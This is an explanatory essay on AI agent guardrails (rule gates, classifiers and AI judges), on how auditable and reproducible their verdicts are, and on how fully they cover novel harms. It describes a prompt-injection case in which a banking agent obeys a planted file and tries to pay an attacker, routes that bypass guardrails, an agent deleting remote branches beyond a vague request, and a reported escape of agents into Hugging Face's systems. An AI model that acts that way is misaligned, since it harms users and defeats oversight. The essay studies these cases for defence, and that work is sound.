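# Reproducible enforcement and coverage of novel harms in AI guardrails

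## Guardrails, verdicts and audits

An AI guardrail is a check, outside a model's own reasoning, that allows what the model is about to say or do, blocks it, or escalates it to a person. Companies use guardrails to screen a chatbot's text before it reaches a user and an agent's actions before they take effect. A guardrail's verdict is its decision on one case, along with any record it leaves.

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps using software tools. The model only produces text, some of which consists of tool calls. A tool call gives the name of a tool and the values to run it with, such as a payment tool with an account and an amount of 50 dollars. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next step. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) lists shell commands, database queries and package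 installs among the calls that agents make, and points out that a single call can delete a file system or send secrets to an attacker.

Guardrails for agents therefore tend to sit between the model and its tools. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains why. Language models do not reliably tell instructions from data, so someone who plants text in a document the agent reads may be able to steer it, an attack known as prompt injection. This makes the model unreliable at enforcing its own limits. But the model can act on the outside world only through the software that runs its tools, so a check at that point applies regardless of what text the model produces.

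A guardrail can only decide on what passes through it, so its position matters. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares positions from the network down to the operating system. A gateway between the harness and the tools receives each call in full, including the payee and amount of a payment. A check inside the harness covers the calls that the harness dispatches. A check in the operating system's kernel can detect nearly everything the agent's processes do, but not the content, so it might register a connection to the bank and miss the payee's name. Toyoda and colleagues listed 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect. They concluded, mostly from analysis and with test runs on four of the routes, that five of the 15 bypass every design except a check in the kernel. Outside the kernel, a guardrail misses harmful actions on those five routes whether it evaluates actions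 with a list of conditions or a capable model, so these gaps have no bearing on which is the better evaluator.

### Three kinds of evaluator

A rule gate applies explicit conditions in code, with no model in the decision. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in Cedar, a language AWS developed for writing such conditions. The example policy allows only the user "John" to process refunds, and only up to $500. AWS's gateway is default-deny, meaning it blocks any action that no policy expressly permits. It would therefore block an $800 refund by John or a refund of any size by anyone else.

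The requirement in this example is "$500 or less" in English, but the code tests for an amount below 500, so John will be refused every time he tries to refund exactly $500. A rule gate applies the code as written, so somebody has to make sure the code matches the requirement.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to sort cases into acceptable and unacceptable. For example, if a video-game forum wants to keep out posts about cheating, its moderators can label a few thousand old posts as about cheating or not, then train a model on those labels to sort new posts. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that such a classifier is never given the policy. It infers a boundary from the examples, so if the forum changes its definition of cheating, it has to retrain the classifier.

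An AI judge is a language model that reads a case and a written policy and decides whether the case violates the policy. The same forum could write a page on what it means by cheating and give it to the judge along with each new post. The judge returns a conclusion with its reasoning, and the forum can change the policy by editing the page. OpenAI recommends this approach for harms that are new or still changing, and for sites without enough examples to train a classifier. It concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can do better.

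The trained classifier falls awkwardly between the rule gate and the AI judge, which contrast more sharply with each other. Like the judge, it can flag wording that nobody put on a list, but it provides neither a written condition for outsiders to read nor an argument for them to assess.

A product's name may not show which kind of guardrail it is. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a "transcript classifier" that is actually an AI judge, because it is a language model given a page of criteria. It sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a programmer asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work in a code project). The agent tried to delete branches on the remote server, though the programmer may have meant only the ones on their own machine. The judge is meant to block that, because the request was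 vague and the deletion irreversible. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that new sessions on several of its plans have used this judge by default since August 14, 2026.

### What auditors do with the records

In an audit, someone who did not make the decisions in question examines whether a system did what it should have done. Most audits of guardrails are what *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) calls compliance audits, which check a system against a law, a regulation or an organization's own policy.

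Audits rely on the guardrail's log. A useful entry records the proposed action, the facts available to the evaluator, the policy version in force, the verdict and the reason for it. Some designs also make later changes to the record detectable. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes one such specification, the Open Agent Passport, under which a fixed check intercepts each tool call and produces a cryptographically signed record.

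The auditor picks some entries and decides them again. With a rule gate, the auditor runs the recorded input through the same code and checks whether it produces the recorded verdict. AWS advertises that Cedar always gives identical requests the same decision and that auditors without a technical background can read its policies. With an AI judge, the auditor has the verdict and usually a written rationale. The auditor can run the model again, but the second run may give a different verdict, and assessing the rationale takes judgment.

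The auditor should also ask whether the log is complete, because a log can be accurate about every payment it records and still omit one that bypassed the guardrail. Toyoda and colleagues show one way to check. They compare a guardrail's decision records with what the operating system observed, and classify each action as checked by the guardrail, bypassing it, or prevented by something else.

How much of this an auditor can do depends on who the auditor is. An internal audit team works for the company. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adopts the Institute of Internal Auditors' professional expectation that the team have unrestricted access to the data, records, systems and people it needs. However, *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that outsiders put little trust in internal audits.

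Contracted auditors are outside firms such as Schellman, which collects independent evidence for AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents issued by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that such auditors need good tools for inspecting logs and access to decision records, and suggests randomly sampling logs as one way to find systems that the audited company did not show them. Regulators may also review logs and documents, according to the survey by Vadlamani and colleagues. Independent researchers and ordinary users can only send inputs and observe outputs, without access to the records.

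Auditors sometimes get little access in practice. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite recent laws in New York City, California and the EU as signs of momentum toward requiring audits and related assessments. They also describe an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the only outside investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public. Auditors working under such terms probably depend a good deal on what the system recorded at the time, and on whether they can test a recorded verdict without the company's help.

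### Rules and standards

Before auditors can say whether a verdict was correct, they need to know what kind of norm the guardrail was applying. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule's content is fixed before the conduct, as with a speed limit of 60, while the decision-maker settles a standard's content when the case comes up, as with "drive reasonably". A camera can establish that a driver doing 70 broke the limit. To decide whether 50 was reasonable on a wet road outside a school, somebody has to consider the road, the weather and the hour, and two sensible police officers might disagree. Their discretion is the room they have to reach different verdicts under the same norm.

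Most real policies, like traffic law, mix precise rules with norms that need interpretation. Anthropic's policy for its coding agent starts with a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading or searching a file, and allows them without consulting a model. It then lists more than twenty default grounds for blocking an action. Some are nearly mechanical, such as pushing code directly to a project's main branch, while others, such as making a system harder to monitor or defend, need interpretation. The judge then has to consider whether the user authorized the action, which depends heavily on interpretation.

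An AI judge can apply rules, such as a speed limit, as well as standards, such as "reasonably". A rule gate can't apply a standard until someone has translated it into conditions, and it then applies those conditions instead of the standard. Courts have long had to decide cases that the written law does not settle. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, think that legal methods of interpretation, such as reasoning by analogy from earlier cases, could guide AI systems when their written instructions don't settle a case.

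### An agent that pays bills

One example is an agent that pays a customer's bills. It can read files, look through the account's history and send money. Its one-line policy allows it to pay only payees the customer has named or has paid before.

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested a slightly longer version of this policy on a public set of simulated banking tasks. They had a language model turn the text into conditions once, in advance, and then ran those conditions as a rule gate. The gate takes its facts only from the customer's messages and tool results, not from the agent's assertions, so getting the agent to write that the customer has approved a transfer doesn't help an attacker.

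In one task, the customer asks the agent to pay the bill in a file called "bill-december-2023.txt". Instead of a bill, the file contains a message to the AI assistant in the name of Emma Johnson, telling it to make a payment to a certain account before doing anything else. The agent follows this instruction and tries to send $50 to the account with the subject line "Spotify Premium". The gate checks for the account in the customer's messages and the history, doesn't find it, refuses the payment and returns an error that names the rule.

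The gate reached a good verdict there without needing to detect that the message was a trick. Across the banking tests, the agent attempted a call with the attacker's account or password in 183 runs, and the gate refused it in all of them. An auditor could confirm each refusal from the recorded account number, the customer's messages and the history.

If the customer makes the same request but the file contains a genuine bill, the gate still blocks the payment, for the same reason. The biller's account number appears only in the bill, and the customer didn't type it and has never paid that account before.

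The customer pointed to a document that names a payee. A bank clerk working under the same policy might well say that she had therefore named the payee, since she asked to pay whoever sent the bill. But she pointed to the Emma Johnson file in the same words, so the clerk would have to explain why the account in that file does not count. The clerk might say that only the first document is clearly a bill, but a careful attacker would then forge a bill.

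Yu and colleagues accept that the rule as written blocks the legitimate payment, because its test cannot distinguish a legitimate account that the agent found by reading from one that an attacker planted. They also ran a rival system, Progent, in which a language model writes a new policy for each request. The request to pay the bill contains no account number, so the policy could not restrict the payment to a specific account, and three attacks on this task succeeded. The written rule also has a weakness, because it allows a payment that nobody requested if the payee is already in the history.

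### The question

Software companies have taken different positions on this. Microsoft's *ADR 0004* (2026), a design decision for its toolkit for governing agents, bars language models from the allow-or-deny decision. Microsoft says this keeps outcomes reproducible, makes tests and audit trails reliable, and requires little enough computation to run the check before every action. It acknowledges that any nuanced reading of open text must then happen elsewhere, for instance when people draft the policy.

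About a month later, OpenAI took the opposite approach for its coding agent. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) describe a separate agent that approves or denies any action reaching outside the coding agent's sandbox, the closed-off area where it may work freely. The reviewing agent considers what the user wanted, the security policy and the likely damage. They write that it "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems.

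Operators need to measure both how much coverage they give up by insisting on reproducible verdicts and how much reproducibility they give up by allowing judgment. Coverage is the share of harmful cases that a guardrail flags, including novel harms, which the rule writers did not anticipate. Reproducibility is harder to define, since it may mean that one evaluator gives the same verdict each time, that several evaluators agree, or that the customer could have predicted the verdict.

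## What makes a verdict reproducible, and how far AI judges manage it

A guardrail's verdicts can be reproducible in at least three senses. Repeatability means that the same evaluator gives the same verdict on an identical input each time. Agreement means that different evaluators reach the same verdict when they apply the same norm to the same case. Predictability means that the people subject to a norm can tell in advance what the verdict will be. Any of these is easy to mistake for validity, which means that the verdict is correct given the policy's purpose, regardless of how consistently the evaluator gives it.

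Measuring a table with a ruler that is a centimetre too short gives the same wrong length every time, so the measurement is repeatable but invalid.

Any of the four can occur without the others. Suppose the bill-paying agent's guardrail scrambled each payment request into a number and blocked the payment if the number was odd. An identical request would always get the same verdict, but no customer could predict it, a second evaluator working from the policy would often disagree, and the verdict would have nothing to do with whether the payment was safe.

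Verdicts can show agreement without the other properties. Five clerks who ignore the policy and follow the same manager's mood each morning might all refuse a payment on Monday and all allow the same payment on Tuesday. Verdicts can also be predictable and nothing else. If one clerk refuses everything on Mondays and approves everything on other days, and another does the same with Tuesdays, a customer who knows their habits can predict every verdict. Yet neither clerk is consistent from day to day, and the two disagree every Monday. Finally, a verdict can be valid but have none of the other properties. An AI judge might correctly block a forged bill on one run when it would have allowed the payment on most others, as would most other judges.

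A single verdict can be valid on its own, but an auditor has to compare several to establish repeatability or agreement. If the policy allows only one right answer for a case, at least one of two conflicting verdicts must be wrong. Matching verdicts may both be wrong, so measuring consistency can expose errors but can't rule them out.

### The auditor's argument for fixed rules

One argument for enforcing guardrail policy through fixed rules is based on auditing. A verdict counts as evidence only if an auditor can reproduce it, and an auditor can reproduce a verdict only if it came from a fixed rule.

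Microsoft adopted this conclusion for its agent toolkit on March 26, 2026. The toolkit evaluates rules from configuration files or policy languages such as Cedar in under a millisecond. Guards built on language models add tens to hundreds of milliseconds and behave probabilistically. Microsoft did not want a mid-task decision to depend on "model mood, prompt quality, or external inference availability". People can still apply judgment when they review findings from shadow mode, in which a policy runs on live actions without blocking any.

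Only one of those three worries, "model mood", is about repeatability. An outage at an outside model service affects availability. A badly written prompt is much like a badly written rule, such as the refund condition that refused exactly $500.

Microsoft was also designing its own product, and audit standard-setters, not Microsoft, decide what counts as audit evidence. Their standards concern company accounts, so they apply to guardrails only by analogy. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditing listed companies. Its *AS 1105* lists seven kinds of audit procedure, including reperformance, which means independently repeating a procedure or control that the company's own staff first carried out.

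The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, on testing internal controls, ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. From weakest to strongest, they are asking staff, watching them work, inspecting documents, and running the control again (re-performance).

But the PCAOB does not require re-performance. The choice of test can depend on the control, as long as auditors don't rely on inquiry alone. For example, an auditor can't rerun the reasoning of a manager who approves large invoices, but can inspect the signed approvals, compare a sample of invoices with the orders behind them, and ask what the manager looks for. Controls that are complex or involve significant judgments count as riskier, and auditors need more evidence for riskier controls. When a person operates the control, the auditor also considers that person's authority and competence. A control can deviate occasionally and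 still count as effective, because no set of controls gives absolute assurance.

The argument also confuses evidence of what a judge decided with evidence that it generally decides well. A log entry recording that a judge allowed a payment at 2:02 p.m. is evidence that it did so, even if nobody can reproduce the verdict. Auditors can separately test whether the judge generally makes good decisions by using a sample of cases.

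The standards do give automated rules an advantage. The PCAOB lets auditors examine every item in a population and gives procedures that can be automated as a suitable case, so an auditor could run a rule gate's code over its whole log. Once auditors have tested a fully automated control, they may also rely on that test in later years without repeating it, provided they verify that the control has not changed and that the company still manages its software properly.

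Auditors have begun to use language models in their own work. The UK Financial Reporting Council's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers these tools, not the guardrails of the companies being audited. It lists unexplained inconsistency with earlier outputs among the known defects of language models. Its remedies include testing on ordinary, unusual and deliberately difficult cases, control over model versions, human review, and recertification when an update materially alters performance. In its example of a tool that summarises board minutes, the firm can certify the tool without perfect accuracy in testing, as long as the output is consistently fit for purpose. Two summaries can meet that standard even if they are worded differently.

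These texts may change. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) opened a consultation in August on revising its audit evidence standard. The board wants to further embed a principles-based, risk-based framework, so it seems unlikely to require re-performance in every case.

The standards support treating re-performance as the best test where a control allows it, but not as a requirement for a verdict to count as evidence. Under them, an operator who chooses a control that relies on judgment should expect auditors to want more evidence of other kinds.

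### Running the same judge twice

The other half of the argument is that only fixed rules are re-performable. Knowing why an AI judge's verdict changes helps us check whether that's true.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperatures above zero, the software draws a token at random, favouring those with high scores. At temperature zero, it takes the top-scoring token, so identical inputs should give identical outputs.

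Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed, the number that determines the random draws, may not make an AI judge's scores reproducible. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests of language models for the German public sector, used OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini as a judge with both settings, and the scores still varied from run to run. OpenAI does not guarantee identical outputs under those settings.

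The usual explanation is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is rounded away. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8 and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

A model's scores come from an enormous number of such additions. Servers process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the software groups the additions. The same request may therefore get very slightly different scores depending on how busy the servers are. This rarely matters, but if two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one scores higher. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a judge that has written "the customer named" will continue differently from one that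 has written "the customer never named", and may reach the opposite verdict.

Engineers can remove this variation with batch-invariant computation, which performs the additions for each request in the same order whatever else is in the batch, but is usually slower. The operator also has to freeze the model by keeping an exact copy of its weights (the numbers that training produced), along with the software, the settings and the type of hardware. An auditor with all of this and the recorded input can rerun the judge and get exactly the same text, even at a higher temperature if the log includes the seed. An operator can arrange this alone with a downloaded model, but with a hosted model it needs the vendor's cooperation and can't rerun old verdicts if the vendor retires the model.

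The code that turns the judge's text into "allow" or "block" needs freezing too. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, mark 210 short answers, and the software could not extract a full set of verdicts for 30 of them. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) ran debates between pairs of judges with code that recorded a vote for answer A whenever it could not read a judge's first reply. They kept neither the raw replies nor a record of when this happened, so they could not tell how many of the votes were real.

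A frozen judge can be as repeatable as a rule gate, so fixed rules aren't the only checks that can be re-performed if re-performing means getting the same output again. But the PCAOB defines reperformance as independent execution. For the bill-paying agent's rule gate, an auditor could write their own few lines of code to check whether the account number appears in the customer's messages or payment history, and expect the same verdicts. Rerunning a frozen judge repeats the company's own computation. This can expose an altered log, but it doesn't show that anyone else applying the policy would decide the same way. To test that, the auditor needs a second judge or a person, and either might disagree with the first judge.

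Freezing a judge also fixes its verdict only for identical inputs. Auditors can rely on one good test of an unchanged rule because its code shows how it will treat the cases they did not try. A frozen judge that blocks a payment may allow the same payment if the request is reworded, so testing one case is weaker evidence of how it will treat similar ones. Fixed rules can also fail on new kinds of input. The PCAOB gives the example of a control that assumes a file will contain only positive amounts, which stops being effective once credits appear, even though it still gives the same result for the same input.

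### How often judges change their verdicts

In *The Coin Flip Judge*, Yagubyan (2026) tested whether two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, gave the same verdict when they judged the same answers repeatedly. The test used 29 questions in ten categories, including maths, coding and ethics, with two good answers to each. Each model compared each pair of answers 50 times, choosing the better one or declaring a tie. In separate runs, it scored each answer from 1 to 10, also 50 times. The temperature was 1, OpenAI's default.

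The main measure is the flip rate, the share of runs that go against the most common verdict on a question. It averaged 13.6% but varied widely between questions. The median question had a flip rate of only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight questions. But each also had eight questions with flip rates above 20%, and one reasoning question reached 56% with GPT-4.1-mini. A rate above 50% is possible only because a tie counts as a third verdict.

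Yagubyan takes the average flip rate of 13.6% to mean that about one evaluation in seven changes on a rerun. That estimate is, if anything, too low, because when two runs differ, either could be the one that departs from the majority. The chance that two runs differ is between 14% and 24%, depending on how the flips are distributed across questions.

Even after 50 runs each, the two judges' majority verdicts matched on only 22 of the 29 questions (76%). In three of the seven mismatches, GPT-4.1-mini declared a tie where the other judge picked a winner.

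Yagubyan then took ten of the questions and gave both judges a second prompt with the same meaning, running each version 20 times. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 question-judge pairs, or 25%. Some of those changes may be due to chance, since the majority of 20 runs can go either way when a judge's verdicts on a question are evenly split. The second prompt also added step-by-step instructions, so it changed more than the wording.

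Setting the temperature to zero cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, with one question still at 50%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to rounding and batching, but answer order could also be a cause. The main experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between runs. If the runs at temperature zero did too, a judge that always preferred the first answer would flip about half the time without any randomness in the model.

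These figures probably overstate how unstable a good guardrail would be today. The judges were small models from 2024 and 2025. The answers were deliberately close in quality, and the judges scored them 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. A guardrail usually assesses one action against a policy, so there is no order to shuffle, and most actions are not borderline.

Actions near the blocking threshold do resemble those close comparisons, though. The repeated scores are a better guide here, because the judge scored one answer at a time. Yagubyan puts the margin of error on a single score at ±1.2 points. With that much noise, a guardrail that blocked anything scoring 7 or more for risk would give unstable verdicts on actions that averaged 6.5 or 7.5.

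### Verdicts about safety

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) tests a task closer to what guardrails do. Six judges, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether a chatbot's responses to two sets of requests were safe. The first set had 300 requests for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The second had 56 requests concerning violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

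On the English responses about violence and crime, the judges gave matching safety verdicts 92% of the time. On regulated advice and automated decisions they matched 74% of the time, which is no better than chance. Chance alone can produce a high match rate when most verdicts are "safe". Two judges who each called a random 95% of responses safe would match on about 90% of them. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It was 0.60 for violence and crime, and −0.04 for regulated advice and automated decisions. Most of what guardrails check is harmless, so two guardrails can match on nearly every case and still disagree about most of the harmful ones.

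Some of the disagreement came from different readings of the question. Unlike the other judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the regulated advice unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at all. The prompt's only criterion was whether the response was safe, which is vague enough to allow both views. The judges agreed closely (alpha = 0.90) on whether the chatbot had refused a request about violence or crime, which is usually clear from the text.

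Vishnubhotla and colleagues also rewrote each response about regulated advice and automated decisions in ten ways and checked whether each judge's verdict stayed the same. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave different versions the same safety verdict 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85% of the time. The other four judges were above 97%, largely because they rated nearly everything safe. Not all of the changed verdicts are mistakes, since some rewrites made the advice more cautious or more confident, and a careful reader might well find cautious advice safer. One case is harder to excuse, in which Gemini rated a response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi translation. Its stated reason was the lack of warnings, but the English version had no warnings either.

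They did not rerun identical inputs, so their results can't separate the effect of rewording from ordinary variation between runs. Dalerci and colleagues, who studied answer quality rather than safety, ran one judge ten times on the same material and then compared judges from three companies. Scores differed two to four times as much between judges as between runs of one judge. In a test of whether an answer was faithful to its source document, GPT-4o Mini required the document to state a causal link explicitly, while Meta's Llama 3.3 accepted an inference. Making either judge more repeatable would not remove that difference.

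All of these judges are smaller or older than the best models of late 2026, and stronger judges tend to be more consistent. Yang and colleagues tested eight judges on a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. When they reversed the order of the answers, the weakest judge changed its verdict 32% of the time, compared with 12% to 15% for the more accurate MiniMax models. Today's best models are probably even less affected by answer order. It is less clear that they would agree with each other about what "safe" means, because two capable models can each consistently apply a different interpretation.

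Upgrading a judge creates a similar problem, since the new version is in effect a different evaluator. Successive MiniMax releases differed in accuracy by at most 2.2 percentage points on the comparisons that Yang and colleagues used. But two equally accurate releases can make errors on different cases, so a payment may go through in May and an identical one may be blocked in June.

### What voting fixes

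An operator who can't freeze a judge can run it several times and take the majority verdict. Suppose a judge flags a certain payment as a violation on 70% of runs. Two single runs then differ 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. With eleven runs, the majority verdict is "violation" when at least six runs return it, which happens 92.2% of the time. Two eleven-run majorities therefore differ 2 × 0.922 × 0.078, or about 14%, of the time.

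How much voting helps depends on how evenly the judge is split:

| Share of runs saying "violation" | Two single runs differ | Two three-run majorities differ | Two eleven-run majorities differ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 18% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 70% | 42% | 34% | 14% |
| 60% | 48% | 46% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Voting is thus least useful for the unstable cases that most need it. Yagubyan found the same pattern by drawing small samples from the 50 runs. A single run matched the 50-run majority 86.6% of the time on average, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. On the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%.

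The 50-run majority in that calculation is only the judge's usual verdict, and nobody has checked whether it is correct. If the payment in the example was in fact legitimate, voting makes the verdict more repeatable but less likely to be valid, because a single run is wrong 70% of the time and an eleven-run majority is wrong 92% of the time.

Yang and colleagues used comparisons with known answers to measure how often this kind of error remains after a vote. Repeated runs of the same judge mostly made the same mistakes. For the smallest judge, using five votes instead of one raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent.

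The errors can also lean in one direction. Zhu wrote short answers whose correct marks were certain, then had Claude Haiku 4.5 check each answer for ten points. On the answers with readable verdicts, the judge was wrong on 4.7% of points. It credited 10.4% of the points that were missing and overlooked only 0.1% of those that were present. A common statistic for a test's internal consistency was 0.52 for both the judge's marks and the correct marks, so it did not reveal the leniency. To find such an error, an operator has to run the judge on cases whose correct verdicts are already known.

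## Which violations fixed rules miss

A rule gate can give the same verdict on a case every time, even when that verdict lets a harm through. Its consistency therefore doesn't measure its coverage, which is the share of harmful cases it flags.

A gate that refuses everything has 100% coverage, so coverage means little without the share of legitimate actions the gate also refuses. The number of harmful cases is hard to establish because somebody has to decide which cases were harmful. If they work from the same policy as the rule writers, a harm that nobody thought of will be missing from both the rules and the count.

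Fixed rules miss harmful actions for four reasons. Take the bill-paying agent, whose policy allows payments only to payees the customer has named or has paid before:

- No clause addresses the harm. The agent emails the customer's bank statements to a stranger, and the policy covers only payments.
- A clause exists, but nobody encoded it. The bank adds a sentence requiring the customer's approval for payments above $1,000, and the engineers never write the condition.
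- The gate cannot see a fact it needs. The policy also forbids paying companies that have closed, but the gate has no access to the company register.
- The act satisfies the rule's words and defeats its purpose. The agent sends $500 to the customer's former landlord, whom she has paid before, although she owes him nothing and didn't ask for the payment.

The emailed statements and the payment to the landlord are novel harms if the policy's writers did not anticipate them, though the writers may have foreseen them and accepted the risk. The missing approval check and the missing register are only incomplete work, because somebody had already foreseen the harm and written it down. A team can find incomplete work by checking where each clause of the policy is enforced and with what data, but this won't reveal a harm that the policy never mentions.

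### Must fixed rules miss novel harms?

People write rules for the cases they foresee, but harms that nobody foresaw will also occur. The gate allows any action that no rule matches, so fixed rules will let novel harms through.

Rules start from foreseen cases but can apply far beyond them. The banking gate that Yu and colleagues tested had three rules, and the attacks on it had nine different goals. Seven of the nine required a payment to an account that the customer had never named or paid, so a single rule about recipients blocked those payments however the attacker worded the request. The rule also stopped attacks that aimed to leak information instead of stealing money, although it never examines what a payment contains.

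This example shows how a rule can cover a harm that its writers never imagined, as long as the harm depends on something the rule checks. It isn't a clean test of unforeseen harms, because Yu and colleagues wrote the banking policy themselves for a public set of attacks.

Many real gates allow any action that their rules don't reject. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four gates for a simulated airline's customer-service agent. If none of the four rejects a tool call, the call runs unchanged. It also runs if a gate crashes, because they did not want faulty gates to cause new refusals. Designers can instead block calls that no gate explicitly approves, and block calls when a gate crashes.

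### Default-deny

Under default-deny, a gate blocks anything that no rule expressly permits. *AnovaX* (2026) describes a simple example, a voice assistant that runs on the user's own computer. A language model drafts a plan, and ordinary code rejects the whole plan if any step uses a tool that isn't on a list of eleven. The developers therefore did not have to anticipate what harm an unlisted tool could do.

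This is standard security advice. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, recommends listing what is allowed rather than what is forbidden, and denying network access by default to code that an agent runs. In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes on his blog, Anthropic argues that passwords and keys that never enter the agent's sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a user, an attacker or a model that finds a "creative" path.

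The choice between allowing and blocking by default also comes up inside a single rule. Yu and colleagues use prohibitions, which block a call while some condition holds, such as the payee being unknown, and preconditions, which block a call until some condition holds, such as the customer having confirmed. If the gate lacks the relevant fact, a prohibition lets the call through and a precondition blocks it. Their system therefore gives preconditions priority for clauses about confirmation and authorization.

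Default-deny also blocks some legitimate work. The recipient rule in the banking gate is a small default-deny, since it refuses every payee that is neither named nor familiar. Yu and colleagues wrote similar policies for three other sets of tasks, with rules that mostly let the agent use an address, channel, file or website only if the user had named it. With these policies in place and no attack under way, the agent's success rate on travel tasks fell from 75% to 70%, which could be chance. It fell from 87.5% to 65% on general office tasks, and from 90.5% to 14.3% on tasks in Slack, a workplace messaging service.

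The Slack gate stopped every attack, and 70.5% of those attacks had succeeded without it. But ordinary Slack work mostly involves acting on things the agent has just read. If a user asks for a summary of an article a colleague posted, the agent has to open a link the user never named, and the rule cannot distinguish that link from a planted one.

People don't tolerate such refusals for long. Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, report from field tests that overly narrow policies lead developers to switch protection off. A less strict approach asks a person about unfamiliar actions. According to *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026), coding agents commonly keep one list of commands to allow and another to deny, and ask the user about everything else. Users get tired of being asked and come to allow most of the commands they are supposed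 to consider. Under both approaches, actions that the rules don't cover end up being allowed again.

Default-deny also does not prevent harm done through permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to pay known payees can pay one of them money that nobody owes. A gate could prevent all such harm only by blocking every action.

A rule gate can block actions that the people who wrote it never considered, so the argument is weaker than it seems. But if the gate permits enough actions to be useful, some of them can still cause novel harms. How many such harms get through depends on how narrowly the rules describe the permitted actions.

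### Clauses that never become code

A gate can miss many harms that are not novel. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how much of a written policy a gate could enforce. The study collected the instruction files that 64 popular code repositories provide for AI coding agents and found 1,361 policies in them, counting as a policy any statement that requires, forbids or sets conditions on something the agent does.

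About 17% of these concern only reasoning, communication or style, such as an instruction to explain one's reasoning before making changes. The other 1,127 concern something a system can observe, such as a file, a command or a network connection.

Of those 1,127, only 26.4% can be enforced from their text alone, such as "Never push to main directly," which names the exact action it forbids. Another 64.2% require knowledge of the project. For example, a gate can't enforce "run the full test suite before committing" until someone supplies the test command. The remaining 9.4% depend on the current task, such as a ban on updating outside software packages without approval.

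26.4% of 1,127 is about 298 policies, or about 22% of the full 1,361. This suggests that policy writers leave out a great deal that they expect readers to know. Many of these policies are about tidy code, however, so the figure is not an estimate of how many harms a gate would catch.

The same study has strong evidence that fixed rules can cover more than the 22%. Zheng and colleagues took the 607 policies that a check in the operating system could enforce, those about commands, file access and connections, or the order in which they happen. They gave an AI agent running GPT-5.5 each policy and its repository, and asked it to write the rule. All 607 rules compiled, with only two needing a second attempt, and each rule cost about three cents. Once a model has supplied the missing context in advance, the gate can apply the result as a fixed rule, which raises the share that fixed rules can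 cover to 45% of all the policies. Most of the rest concern the contents of files, which Zheng and colleagues leave to other tools.

However, a rule that compiles can still be wrong. Zheng and colleagues tested 38 of the policies on 114 staged violations, with a different model writing the rules, and the gate detected 77.2%. The model then saw the missed violations and revised its rules once, which raised detection to 94.7% on the same 114 violations. The higher figure therefore measures how well rules work after someone has pointed out their gaps, which a team can't count on before the first harm occurs.

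According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a correct translation requires the text and the rule to agree in every situation the deployed agent could reach. The paper finds that existing systems usually rely on one unchecked model call, which does not guarantee this agreement.

Yu and colleagues studied errors in translating written policies into rules. They used the airline and retail policies from τ²-bench, a public benchmark of simulated customer service. A language model proposed rules from each policy, and fixed checks then repaired or rejected any rule that could not work as written. The checks found such defects in 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the retail ones.

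For example, the retail policy tells the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that perform authentication, until the customer was authenticated. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks in a separate trial, 8 of the 14 airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not function.

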